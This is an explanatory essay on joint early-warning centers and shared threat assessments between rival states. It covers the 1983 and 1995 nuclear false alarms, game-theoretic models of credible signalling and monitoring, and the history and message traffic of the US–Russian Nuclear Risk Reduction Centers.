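# Joint Early-Warning Centers and Shared Threat Assessments Between Rival States

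## What are joint warning centers and shared threat assessments for?

A joint early-warning center is a site where staff from two rival states work together and compare what their warning systems have detected. In a joint threat assessment, experts or officials from rival states agree on one written judgment of a danger. Both are among the arrangements that rivals, mostly the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), have tried since the early 1960s, ranging from a direct line between two capitals to plans for jointly built satellites. Their main purpose is to keep either side from going to war over an attack that is not happening.

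Early warning means detecting a missile launch, or another dangerous event, soon enough for leaders to decide what to do. Most experience with early warning comes from nuclear missiles, where the time available is a matter of minutes.

### How missile warning works

A ballistic missile's engines burn only for the first few minutes of flight, but infrared sensors on satellites can detect their heat almost at once. In the current US system, the satellites send their data to ground stations, which forward it to command centers in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon (Knight-Boyle, *All the King's Weapons*, 2025). Warning crews there give their commanders a first estimate of how confident they are that an attack is under way. The president could hear of the launch within minutes.

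Five US radar sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can then detect missiles in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch. Radar works on a different physical principle from infrared sensors. A bright reflection that causes a false alarm in an infrared sensor will probably not cause one in a radar too, so agreement between the two is much better evidence than either alone. But Knight-Boyle points out that a president under this much time pressure may decide before the radar data arrive.

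A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time needed to confirm the attack and get US missiles out of their silos, which leaves the president two or three minutes at best to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) puts the figure at less than ten minutes. Missiles from submarines can arrive sooner. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, estimated that a submarine in the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after Russian radars first detected its missiles.

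### Why one state's false alarm endangers its rival

The minutes matter because of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before it lands. Missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, and a state that waits may lose them. If it can fire them in time, a surprise attack on the silos gains the attacker very little. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, allows that this may strengthen deterrence, but it requires keeping missiles on constant alert. The United States has kept the option open since the Cold War, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The option already worried officials in the Carter administration. A critique from that administration, published by the National Security Archive (2019), conceded that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but held that "he shouldn't,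 as a matter of policy, have to do so."

When a state is prepared to launch on warning, a fault in its sensors can endanger its rival. If a Russian sensor falsely indicated an American attack and Russian leaders believed it, they could launch missiles at American cities. The United States and Russia therefore each have a direct interest in the other's sensors working well, even though they are rivals.

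Podvig (2002) argues in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the short times also force the procedures to be almost automatic, leaving little or no time to recognize an error, let alone correct it. According to Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, Soviet designers removed a visual channel that had let an operator help evaluate the alarm, reasoning that better-trained people had designed the algorithm. The computer raises the threat level by itself, and the operator can only argue over a separate line that it is wrong.

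Analysts dispute whether Moscow ever meant to launch on warning, and much of the argument over the famous false alarms stems from this disagreement. Podvig thinks it was never the main option. Soviet satellites could detect launches from missile fields in the continental United States but not from submarine patrol areas, and the radar network also had gaps. Soviet planners also expected a "period of tensions" lasting hours or days before any nuclear use, during which they could ready their forces. Forden and colleagues report that some Western analysts believe Russian doctrine calls for launching even against a less-than-massive attack.

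Warning data can also reassure leaders that no attack is under way. On November 9, 1979, a training tape simulating a massive Soviet strike ended up in a live computer at the US command center in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, and missile crews strapped themselves into their chairs. US leaders then looked at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches. Forden and colleagues judge that the most important function of those satellites up to 2000 had been to assure leaders that nobody had fired. Joint warning arrangements are largely meant to give the other side the same assurance.

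### The Soviet satellite error of September 26, 1983

Soviet radars gave the leadership perhaps 15 minutes of warning. To extend this to about 30, the Soviet Union had recently begun using satellites called Oko ("eye"). They viewed the US missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the earth's disk, so that a missile's plume would stand out against black space and the long path through the air would weaken sunlight reflected off clouds before it reached the sensor.

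The design failed shortly after midnight. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) reconstructs the geometry. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometers up, and in line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. High clouds over Malmstrom probably reflected sunlight at the satellite, which can happen near the equinox. As different clouds caught the light, the system registered first one launch and eventually five. Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not handle reflections of the sun.

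Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow. He told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the siren howled, the screen showed the word "launch", and the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. He expected a real American attack to be massive, not limited to five missiles. The ground radars showed nothing, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). The alert had also passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so smoothly that he grew suspicious. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later, nothing had exploded. He later put the odds of a real attack that night at 50-50. He received a reprimand for errors in the logbook.

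The BBC probably overstates the risk when it treats Soviet retaliation as almost certain had Petrov confirmed the attack. The alerts had already gone automatically to the General Staff, so his was not the only judgment that mattered, and if Podvig is right about Soviet doctrine, nobody would have fired on satellite data alone. But tensions were already high. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for a real attack. Nobody knows how the General Staff would have responded to a confirmed alarm that month.

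The Soviet Union fixed the fault on its own. From the following year it apparently kept a backup satellite over the Atlantic, so that one of two viewing angles would always be free of glare. The incident stayed secret until the early 1990s. There is no account of anyone in Moscow asking Washington whether it had launched missiles, though Washington knew for certain that none had left Montana.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 25, 1995

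In the second case, a foreign government did give advance notice. On December 21, 1994, Norway's Foreign Ministry wrote to neighboring countries, including Russia, that scientists would launch a research rocket between January 15 and February 10, depending on the weather. The letter reached the Russian Foreign Ministry but, for reasons still unknown, never reached the Defense Ministry or the crews who staffed the warning system (Gottemoeller and Zhukov 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*).

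Norway had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962, but none as big as this one, a four-stage Black Brant XII that Norwegian scientists and NASA built to study the northern lights. On a low-resolution radar, it looked much like a US Trident submarine missile. Forden and colleagues found that the rocket's burned-out third stage trailed it at about the same distance as a Trident's discarded first stage, and that it shed its nosecone at a similar height and speed. The rocket was heading away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that missiles from the American Great Plains would take to Moscow. A Trident there could have set off nuclear explosions at high altitude to blind Russian radars before a larger strike.

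David Hoffman described what happened next in a *Washington Post* article that a US senator placed in the Congressional Record (Roberts 1998, *NATO Expansion*). The radar operators knew they could be reprimanded for a false alarm but feared the threat was real, so they reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty passed the alert upward for much the same reason. The alert then activated the three "nuclear briefcases", the portable terminals that President Boris Yeltsin, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff kept near them. A Russian president who wants to retaliate before missiles land has about eight minutes. Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for around ten minutes, until it was near the top of its flight, and then ended the alert. The rocket fell into the sea.

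Experts disagree about how close this came to disaster. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age." Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Russian military research institute, saw no danger at all. The Western and Russian accounts collected in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) even disagree on whether the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. Yeltsin said it did. Podvig, interviewed for the article, called this highly unlikely and found it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin a day later. He rated the danger 3 out of 10 because the Russian system is not built to launch anything in response to a single missile. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, accepts that the briefcase was active but adds that the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews.

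Russian newspapers suggested reasons the military might have exaggerated the danger. The war in Chechnya was making the army look weak, and the warning forces were trying to prevent a takeover by the missile forces. Podvig's informants knew the system from the inside, and they may have had their own reasons to defend it. On balance, the calmer reading looks stronger, because there was only one missile and no political crisis, and Russia's satellites, then at full strength, showed no launches from the American missile fields.

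But those favorable circumstances may not recur. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, argued in *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (Common Dreams, 2015) that low tensions had helped in 1995 and that the same alarm would be far more dangerous two decades later. The satellites were an even less durable safeguard. Podvig records that a fire at their control center in May 2001 left Russia with no warning from space for almost four months.

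### Forms of cooperation, from shallow to deep

In both cases, someone abroad already had a fact that the crews lacked. States can share such facts in several ways. Deeper forms of sharing generally reveal more about a state's own sensors and judgment, and they require more trust in the other side's.

1. A hotline lets leaders exchange messages in an emergency. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963 to reduce the risk of misunderstanding between their supreme commanders, as the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation notes.
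2. Notification is a message in an agreed format about an event such as a missile test. Since a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow have had a duty to announce ballistic missile launches to each other through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two national offices joined by a permanent link.
3. In an exchange of processed data, each side passes on what its own sensors have observed, after filtering out whatever would expose their weaknesses. The joint center that the United States and Russia agreed to build in Moscow, and never opened, was meant for work of this kind.
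4. Shared sensors are instruments that both sides help to build and whose data both receive. RAMOS, a US–Russian project for observation satellites, dates from 1992, but no satellite ever flew.
5. A joint assessment moves from data to judgment. In 2009 US and Russian experts published a single evaluation of Iran's nuclear and missile potential.
6. A joint forecast would give both sides the same probabilities for events that have not happened yet. The example here is hypothetical: an AI forecaster that rival states run together.

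Deeper is not always better. In 1995 simple notification would have been enough, had the letter gone to the right ministry.

### Inadvertent war and deliberate attack

Joint warning centers and shared threat assessments are mainly meant to prevent inadvertent war, which starts from error or misreading. The cause can be a faulty sensor or a misjudgment of the other side's intentions. If Soviet leaders had struck first in November 1983 because they mistook NATO's Able Archer exercise for a real attack, they would have given the order deliberately, but the war would still have come from a misreading, and better information might have prevented it.

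The same arrangements do little against a government that has decided to attack. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that filtering American satellite data and sending it to Moscow over a dedicated line would cost about $5 million in the first five years, a tiny amount compared with spending on nuclear forces. Forden and colleagues questioned whether Russian leaders would believe that the United States would send them accurate data during its own surprise attack. Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who think well of the notification centers, likewise credit them with reducing miscalculation and leave deliberate escalation to other strategies. They see an indirect benefit when a state makes nuclear threats for leverage, because routine messages rule out harmless events and so make the real threats easier to recognize.

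The two superpowers also had different fears. In the early 1980s, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, Americans who called for risk reduction worried about misinterpretation and about third parties dragging both sides into a war. Soviet leaders feared an attack by the United States itself, so a communication channel with it was less useful to them.

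## When does it pay a rival to share what it knows, and when will it be believed?

A government that fears a deliberate attack has little reason to trust its rival's assurance that none is coming. Whether a joint center could make that assurance more credible depends on what the rival gains by telling the truth and whether it could give the same assurance if it were lying. Economists and political scientists have studied both questions since about 1980, though most of their work is not about missiles.

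### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any real warning system.

Suppose a state's sensors catch 99% of attacks and give a false alarm 0.1% of the time when there is no attack. In calm times its leaders put the chance that an attack is under way at 1 in 10,000. Out of a million such occasions, 100 would be real attacks, and 99 of those would trigger the alarm. The other 999,900 would produce about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm in calm times therefore means about a 9% chance of attack.

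In a crisis, the leaders might put the chance of attack at 1 in 100 before any alarm sounds. A million such occasions would include 9,900 real alarms and 990 false ones, so an alarm from the same sensors would mean a 91% chance of attack.

Now the rival reports "no attack." If it would send the same message whether or not it was attacking, the report doesn't change the probability of an attack. Suppose instead that the rival sends data to support its claim, and that an attacker could fake such data only 10% of the time, while an innocent rival could supply them 99% of the time. The odds of an attack then shrink by a factor of 9.9, and the probabilities fall to about 1% and 50%.

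| What the leaders know | Chance of attack, calm times | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.01% | 1% |
| The alarm | 9% | 91% |
| The alarm and a bare denial | 9% | 91% |
| The alarm and data that are hard to fake | 1% | 50% |
| The alarm, and the expected data never come | 90% | 99.9% |

The crisis column shows that when leaders already expect an attack, evidence good enough to settle the matter in calm times still leaves about a 50% chance of one. To bring that figure down to 1%, the data would have to be so hard to fake that an attacker would succeed only once in a thousand attempts.

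The last row follows from the same assumptions, because if an innocent rival almost always delivers information, its silence will look like a sign of guilt. Milgrom, in *Good news and bad news*, found the same pattern in markets, where buyers assume that whatever a salesman withholds is unfavorable to the product. A joint center with a reputation for reliability would create a new danger, because a cut cable during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack.

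The arithmetic also holds only if the rival's data and the alarm fail independently. If glare off the same clouds caused false readings on both sides' satellites, the second reading would add almost nothing.

### When words alone are enough

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it affects the sender and the listener only through what the listener then does. Cheap talk can still be useful. A stranger who asks for the time usually gets an honest answer, because nobody gains by lying.

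The classic treatment is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender who knows the value of something sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. They showed that when the two want different responses, the sender divides the range of possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences grow more alike.

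A rival can sometimes believe a coarse message when it could not believe an exact one. Suppose a missile accident in one state poses a danger to its neighbor that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the first state knows the value. The neighbor wants its response to equal the danger, while the first state always wants a response 0.1 lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the response it wants. The neighbor cannot trust an exact figure, because the first state would understate it. But it can trust a report that the danger is "minor", meaning below 0.7, or "serious", meaning above. It responds at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "minor" and 0.85 for "serious". When the danger is exactly 0.7, the first state wants a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both. Below 0.7 it prefers the response to "minor" and above 0.7 the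 response to "serious", so it never gains by using the wrong word. If the two sides' preferred responses differ by 0.25 instead of 0.1, no message conveys any information.

Crawford and Sobel assume a single exchange between rational parties who know how much their interests differ. Their main theorem still holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021) had to repair the proof in their *Corrigendum*.

This suggests that a joint center would do better to use a few broad, agreed categories of event than finely graded judgments, and that it would work best on events that both sides want to survive. When a state fires a missile by accident, both sides badly want the rival to understand that it was an accident. But a state that fired on purpose wants its rival to believe something false, so its denial is no more credible than the bare denial in the table.

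Sensor data are more credible than words but fall short of proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes one tradition that assumes people can withhold information but cannot lie, and another, begun by Crawford and Sobel, that lets them say anything without penalty. A warning center fits better between the two, where lying is possible but difficult. The 10% in the example represents that difficulty. An attacker would have to fabricate a satellite feed minute by minute, in front of the other side's officers, and keep it consistent with what that side's own radars show.

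### Private information and the incentive to mislead

War costs both sides something, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states sometimes fight anyway. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both put their chances of winning at 50%, each expects to get $30 from a war, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80, and no split of the $100 can give both that much.

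More generally, suppose A puts its chance of winning at *p* and B puts its own at *r*. They can settle only if *p* + *r* − 1 is no larger than their combined costs, measured as a share of the stake. Political scientists call it mutual optimism when the estimates add up to more than 1.

Fearon argues that rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimates, so mutual optimism between them must come from private information, meaning facts that only one side has. Sharing those facts would produce a common estimate and reveal a settlement, but states have an incentive to misrepresent them. A state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it to preserve the element of surprise.

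The 1904 war between Japan and Russia shows why a state may struggle to convince a rival of what it knows. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided the attack began immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. If the Russians had known this, they might have offered more over Korea and Manchuria. But they had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have made a Japanese victory less likely.

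On July 18, 1914, the German state secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was largely true but had little effect, because a bluffing Russia would have said the same. In Fearon's model, if state B loses nothing by announcing what it would fight over, and state A does not choose among demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war does not change. Signals that carry a burden or risk for the sender, such as mobilizing troops, are more believable, but they often make war more likely.

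A state that has not launched a missile nearly always wants its rival to know that. But it has reasons to distort how well its radars work or how much it would risk for a disputed island. A joint center could therefore correct a mistake about an event in progress, but could do much less about each side's optimism about winning a war. A mobilization meant to show resolve falls between these cases, because the government wants its rival to be somewhat afraid. It may not want its officers at the center to explain that the movements are harmless, and it may hold back data when they would be most useful.

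Some dangers would remain even if both sides knew everything. Fearon compares two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight but would each shoot the other in the back if they could. Let A's chance of winning be *p_f* if it strikes first and *p_s* if it strikes second. When *p_f* − *p_s* exceeds the combined costs of war, no peaceful division is stable, because at least one side always does better by attacking. If striking first raised A's chance from 40% to 70% and the war's combined costs were 20% of the stake, shared data would not help. Powell (2006) also uses commitment problems of this kind to explain what information-based explanations leave out. A joint center can only correct what each side believes about the other, so it cannot remove a temptation to strike first that depends on how vulnerable the weapons are.

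*War Is in the Error Term* criticizes Fearon's account. It argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, a center that reduced uncertainty would make war less likely, but nobody could identify a particular war it had prevented.

Fearon also treats each state as a single rational actor, which real governments are not. In *Lost in Transmission*, Casler and Jost (2025) studied India's negotiations with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965, using sources from six countries, and found that a state's own bureaucracy can garble the message it intends to send a rival. The 1995 Norwegian letter got lost on the receiving side. A joint center is a fairly good remedy for such failures because it puts the message directly in front of people who know what it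 means. It might also help when analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts because the world is complicated, a cause of disagreement that Fearon sets aside as not strictly rational. Officers looking at the same screen can at least find out where their reasoning differs.

### Whom would each side believe?

When rivals cannot believe each other, a neutral third party may not be able to vouch for them credibly. Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that neutrality would make such a mediator hard to believe, at least about a rival's willingness to fight.

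In the model, one state is content with the status quo but does not know whether its opponent would go to war to change it. A mediator with imperfect information about this makes a report, and the first state then decides how much to concede. A report that the opponent is resolute leads it to concede more, which makes war less likely, while a report that the opponent is weak has the opposite effect. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore say "resolute" whatever the evidence, so the first state ignores the report. It can believe a mediator who partly shares its preferences, because such a mediator would be willing to say that the opponent was weak if that were true. But it cannot believe a fanatical supporter, who would urge large demands regardless of the risk.

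Kydd's 2002 draft illustrates this with two cases. In 1982 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig, who sympathized with Britain but tried to act as an impartial broker, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin gave the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević a similar warning about a NATO ground invasion. Russia sympathized with Serbia, and Milošević gave in. The comparison is suggestive, but the messenger's sympathies were not the only difference between the cases, since NATO had been bombing Serbia for weeks by then.

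Mediation can make war more likely even when everyone believes the mediator. In the draft's numerical example, it lowers the chance of war by about 7 percentage points at best, but raises it by about 3 points where the first state would otherwise have made a large concession, because an honest report that the rival is weak encourages that state to hold out for more.

For a joint center, the argument counts against an international staff loyal only to peace. Such a staff would be tempted to call every alarm false, and a report of "false alarm" issued whatever the sensors show is again just a bare denial. Each government would have better reason to believe its own officers, who would want it to know if an attack were coming. This is a good argument for mixed staffing, but officers can vouch only for what they have seen, and in a rival's building they may see only what the host chooses to show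 them.

Kydd allows two exceptions, and a warning center could benefit from both. The first is a neutral expert who reports on something both sides are unsure about, such as the likely effects of an agreement, rather than on one side's hidden resolve. Whether an unknown object over the Arctic is a research rocket seems to be that kind of question, provided neither side launched it as an attack.

The other exception is reputation. A mediator who hopes for further work has a reason to be honest, although Kydd notes that its claims may never be tested. If the first state concedes and peace holds, nobody learns whether the opponent would have fought. A warning center's claims are easier to check, because a "no attack" report is proved right or wrong within half an hour. But the record would consist entirely of harmless events, and a government planning a surprise attack would have good reason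 to build up a spotless record.

Later work is somewhat more favorable to honest brokers. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, examines how mediators build trust between two parties rather than convey resolve. In that setting, a mediator fails if it is biased toward one side or interested only in cooperation. The best mediator cares about the issue and holds a moderate position on it. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, add that democracies are more credible mediators because their press is more likely to expose a deception. In a center that two rivals run without outsiders, a record of the data that both sides could inspect afterward would serve the same purpose.

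### Data that reassure can also expose

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why a state may refuse to share hard-to-fake data even when it has nothing to hide.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that wants to be sure it does not. A deal with monitoring holds only if cheating does not pay, which they express as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here *k* is the cost of an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that it succeeds in a given period, and *G* is the gain from success. *S* is the value the deal creates, which the cheater loses if caught. τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ discounts the future. The faster a state could arm and the more it would gain, the higher τ has to be, which sets a minimum level of openness.

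There is also a maximum amount of monitoring that a deal can allow. Inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, such as how the guards work or how empty the depots are. If the monitoring state learns too much, it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal. An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If monitoring revealed nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

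Iraq before 2003 is a striking example of a state that withheld information even though sharing it would have prevented a war. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. But to verify this, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that both concealed the weapons programs and guarded him personally. That access could have endangered him, because Washington was helping his opponents try to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. American officials mostly took his obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

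Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed its military weakness, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped relying on British protection. Limits on battleships succeeded because no country could hide a battleship under construction, so inspections weren't needed.

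The trade-off can change, however. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it could not accept them on its own soil. The later proposal gave inspectors access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their military was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect important secrets. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

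Coe and Vaynman wrote about arms control, and their argument applies imperfectly to early warning. In their main model, monitoring can miss cheating but never reports cheating that did not happen, whereas joint warning centers exist because of false alarms. They do note that frequent false positives would make a deal harder to sustain, since an honest state could still be punished.

A raw feed from a warning satellite could show a rival where the satellite is blind and which missile plumes are too faint for it to detect, which would help someone planning a surprise attack. This is why Washington and Moscow meant to filter the data they exchanged. But filtered data are easier to fake. If filtering raised an attacker's chance of faking the data from 10% to 50%, the data would lower the crisis figure in the worked example only from 91% to 83%. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*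 (Weisiger, 2024) lists the same difficulty among the technical challenges of any new treaty, since rivals have to prove compliance without making espionage easier.

Coe and Vaynman see a few ways around this problem. A trusted third party could do the monitoring and report only whether the state complies, though Iraq's experience shows why a state might fear that its enemy will infiltrate it. Better satellites let each side see more for itself, and more open societies have less to lose from inspection. The most promising approach for a warning center is probably to do what the missile negotiators did, which was to find the narrowest question that needed an answer and build an instrument that revealed only that answer.

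### Does more transparency always mean more security?

Transparency does not always reduce danger, although the usual argument for it is that it dispels unwarranted fears and keeps governments from assuming the worst. Iraq had good reason to think that inspections would endanger its rulers, and in Kydd's model, some honest reports raise the risk of war.

Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969, in which neither side wanted war. Four led to war anyway. They concluded that openness usually did not improve the chances of peace, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*. In a later book, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Limits of Transparency*, Lord argued that some disputes rest on real conflicts of interest, which disclosure will not remove. Information about military capabilities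 can also reveal that a state is weak and encourage a stronger one to attack it.

Defenders of transparency can reasonably reply that seven crises are a small sample, and that in all of them relations had already broken down. Disputes that openness calmed early never became crises, so such a study leaves them out. Much of the openness in these studies is also general, unlike a dedicated channel between two warning staffs. Newspapers, politicians and officials all talk at once, and a rival has to guess who speaks for the government when the angriest may be the loudest. Even Lord holds that transparency is, on balance, good for international politics and may prevent conflict in some cases, though she doubts that it offers an easy route to peace.

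The defense is most convincing when the disclosure is narrow. In September 1983, the Soviet command needed to know only whether missiles had left Montana. An American answer backed by data would have revealed very little about US forces. But Moscow might not have believed it that month, because Soviet leaders were already in the situation described in the table's crisis column.

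## What have the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers achieved?

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers make this kind of narrow disclosure every day. Since 1988, an office in Washington and another in Moscow have sent each other short messages in agreed formats about events such as missile tests and weapons inspections. The senators who first proposed the centers wanted them to do considerably more than this.

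### From crisis centers to a message service

In 1982 Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, proposed "crisis control centers" in Washington and Moscow. According to the US State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012), the centers would have exchanged information on missile launches, nuclear accidents and incidents at sea, and kept a reliable channel open in a crisis. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe a 1983 interim report in which the senators' working group proposed a broader role for the centers. Staff would watch around the clock for anything that might lead to a nuclear incident, stay in close contact during an act of nuclear terrorism, and discuss the two sides' nuclear doctrines and forces. These exchanges would all be voluntary. The Defense Department was recommending more modest steps at the time, such as adding a fax capability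 to the hotline.

In 1984 a Senate resolution urged President Reagan to negotiate. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the crises of fall 1983 had added momentum in Washington, but the senators could have known only part of what had happened, because the Soviet satellite error was still secret and US intelligence agencies did not thoroughly reconstruct Soviet fears of that period until 1990.

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed at Geneva in November 1985 to let experts explore the idea. The experts met informally in May and August 1986, and formal negotiations in 1987 took only three days, according to the official history in FAS's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. The two foreign ministers signed the agreement on September 15, 1987. At the ceremony, Reagan thanked both senators and called the link the first new direct channel between the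 capitals since the hotline, according to a transcript from the Reagan Library (1987).

Under the agreement, each government sets up and controls a center in its own capital and staffs it as it sees fit, so there are two national centers rather than a joint one. The centers pass on the notifications in an attached list, which the two governments can change by mutual consent. The original list included missile launches that both sides already had to announce under agreements from 1971 and 1972. Representatives meet at least once a year to discuss how the system is working, and either side can leave on 12 months' notice. According to the official history, the centers have no crisis management role, and the hotline remains the channel for heads of government.

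Several American commentators, including Barry Blechman, who had belonged to the Nunn–Warner group, suspected that the Reagan administration had narrowed the plan for the centers to limit Congress's influence over its arms talks. Gottemoeller and Zhukov respond by citing CIA reports from the time of the negotiations, which say that the US delegation suggested various roles for the centers, including notifications of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters.

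The CIA reports are good evidence against the simplest version of the suspicion, but they leave part of the question open. Soviet insistence on nuclear matters would explain why the centers did not start with notices of ordinary military exercises, but not why they never discussed nuclear doctrine. Perhaps neither government wanted that discussion. Even supporters of the plan had modest expectations by then. In 1986 Blechman and Michael Krepon, another member of the group, wrote that most of the centers' work would be technical and would come before any crisis. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences report concluded that the centers might be better at avoiding crises than at managing them.

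### How a notification travels

If Russia plans to test a long-range missile, its officials can send a launch notice without asking a minister each time, because both governments have approved the format in advance. Negotiators settled years earlier which events require a message and what the message must contain. A launch notice might give the general type of missile, the launch period, the launch area and the direction of flight.

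The Russian center, inside the Ministry of Defense, sends the message over a dedicated satellite link. The link first used a secure fax system, which the two sides agreed to replace with scanned files in the mid-1990s. It is separate from the hotline and connects only the two governments, so the recipient can be confident about who sent the message.

In Washington the message arrives at the State Department, where watch officers are on duty at all hours. They translate it into English (they also handle French, German, Spanish and Italian, for messages from other countries) and pass it to the agencies that need it. Notice of a missile test has to reach the people who run the warning system. The Norwegian letter of 1995 was not passed on to the Russian radar crews. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think sending it through the Russian center would have prevented the alarm, though someone there would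 still have had to tell the crews.

Operators also test the line every two hours, with a person at each end, which adds up to about 4,400 tests a year. That is more than twice the number of messages the two countries exchanged in 2022 under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. Few of the tests provide new information, but operators are likely to discover a fault within hours, and they get used to answering.

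### What the message counts measure

The two centers exchanged their first message on March 22, 1988, and began formal operations on April 1. The first Soviet treaty notification arrived on June 2. By the end of the year the centers had exchanged 1,800 messages, almost all of which the US State Department attributes to the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. By the tenth anniversary, annual traffic had reached about 15,000 messages, in support of nearly 20 agreements. New START alone had produced more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023.

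The 1988 and New START totals include only messages between Washington and Moscow, while the 15,000 includes everything that passed through the US center. By then the center was also handling data on conventional forces in Europe and on chemical weapons, and had direct or indirect contact with more than 100 countries. In 2013 the United States and Russia added notifications about cyber incidents. The US center took the name National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in 2021 to reflect its wider work.

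Jody Daniel, director of the US center, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov a breakdown of its messages for six recent years. The breakdown combines incoming and outgoing messages, except for New START, and omits categories that never reached 20 messages in a year.

| Agreement | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START, received from Russia | 1,035 | 941 | 854 | 825 | 677 | 891 |
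| New START, sent to Russia | 1,172 | 1,479 | 1,514 | 1,295 | 1,027 | 1,182 |
| Vienna Document (military activities in Europe) | 1,643 | 1,784 | 1,918 | 1,124 | 1,276 | 1,597 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 1,191 | 1,158 | 1,024 | 957 | 925 | 899 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 1,001 | 647 | 1,004 | 578 | – | – |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 132 | 131 | 171 | 118 | 113 | 199 |
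| Hague Code of Conduct (missile and space launches) | 46 | 48 | 44 | 131 | 132 | 180 |
| Service and miscellaneous | 10 | 27 | 13 | 12 | 2 | 12 |

The United States and Russia kept exchanging messages under New START in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Traffic rose that year from 1,704 messages to 2,073, even though other ties between the two countries had broken down.

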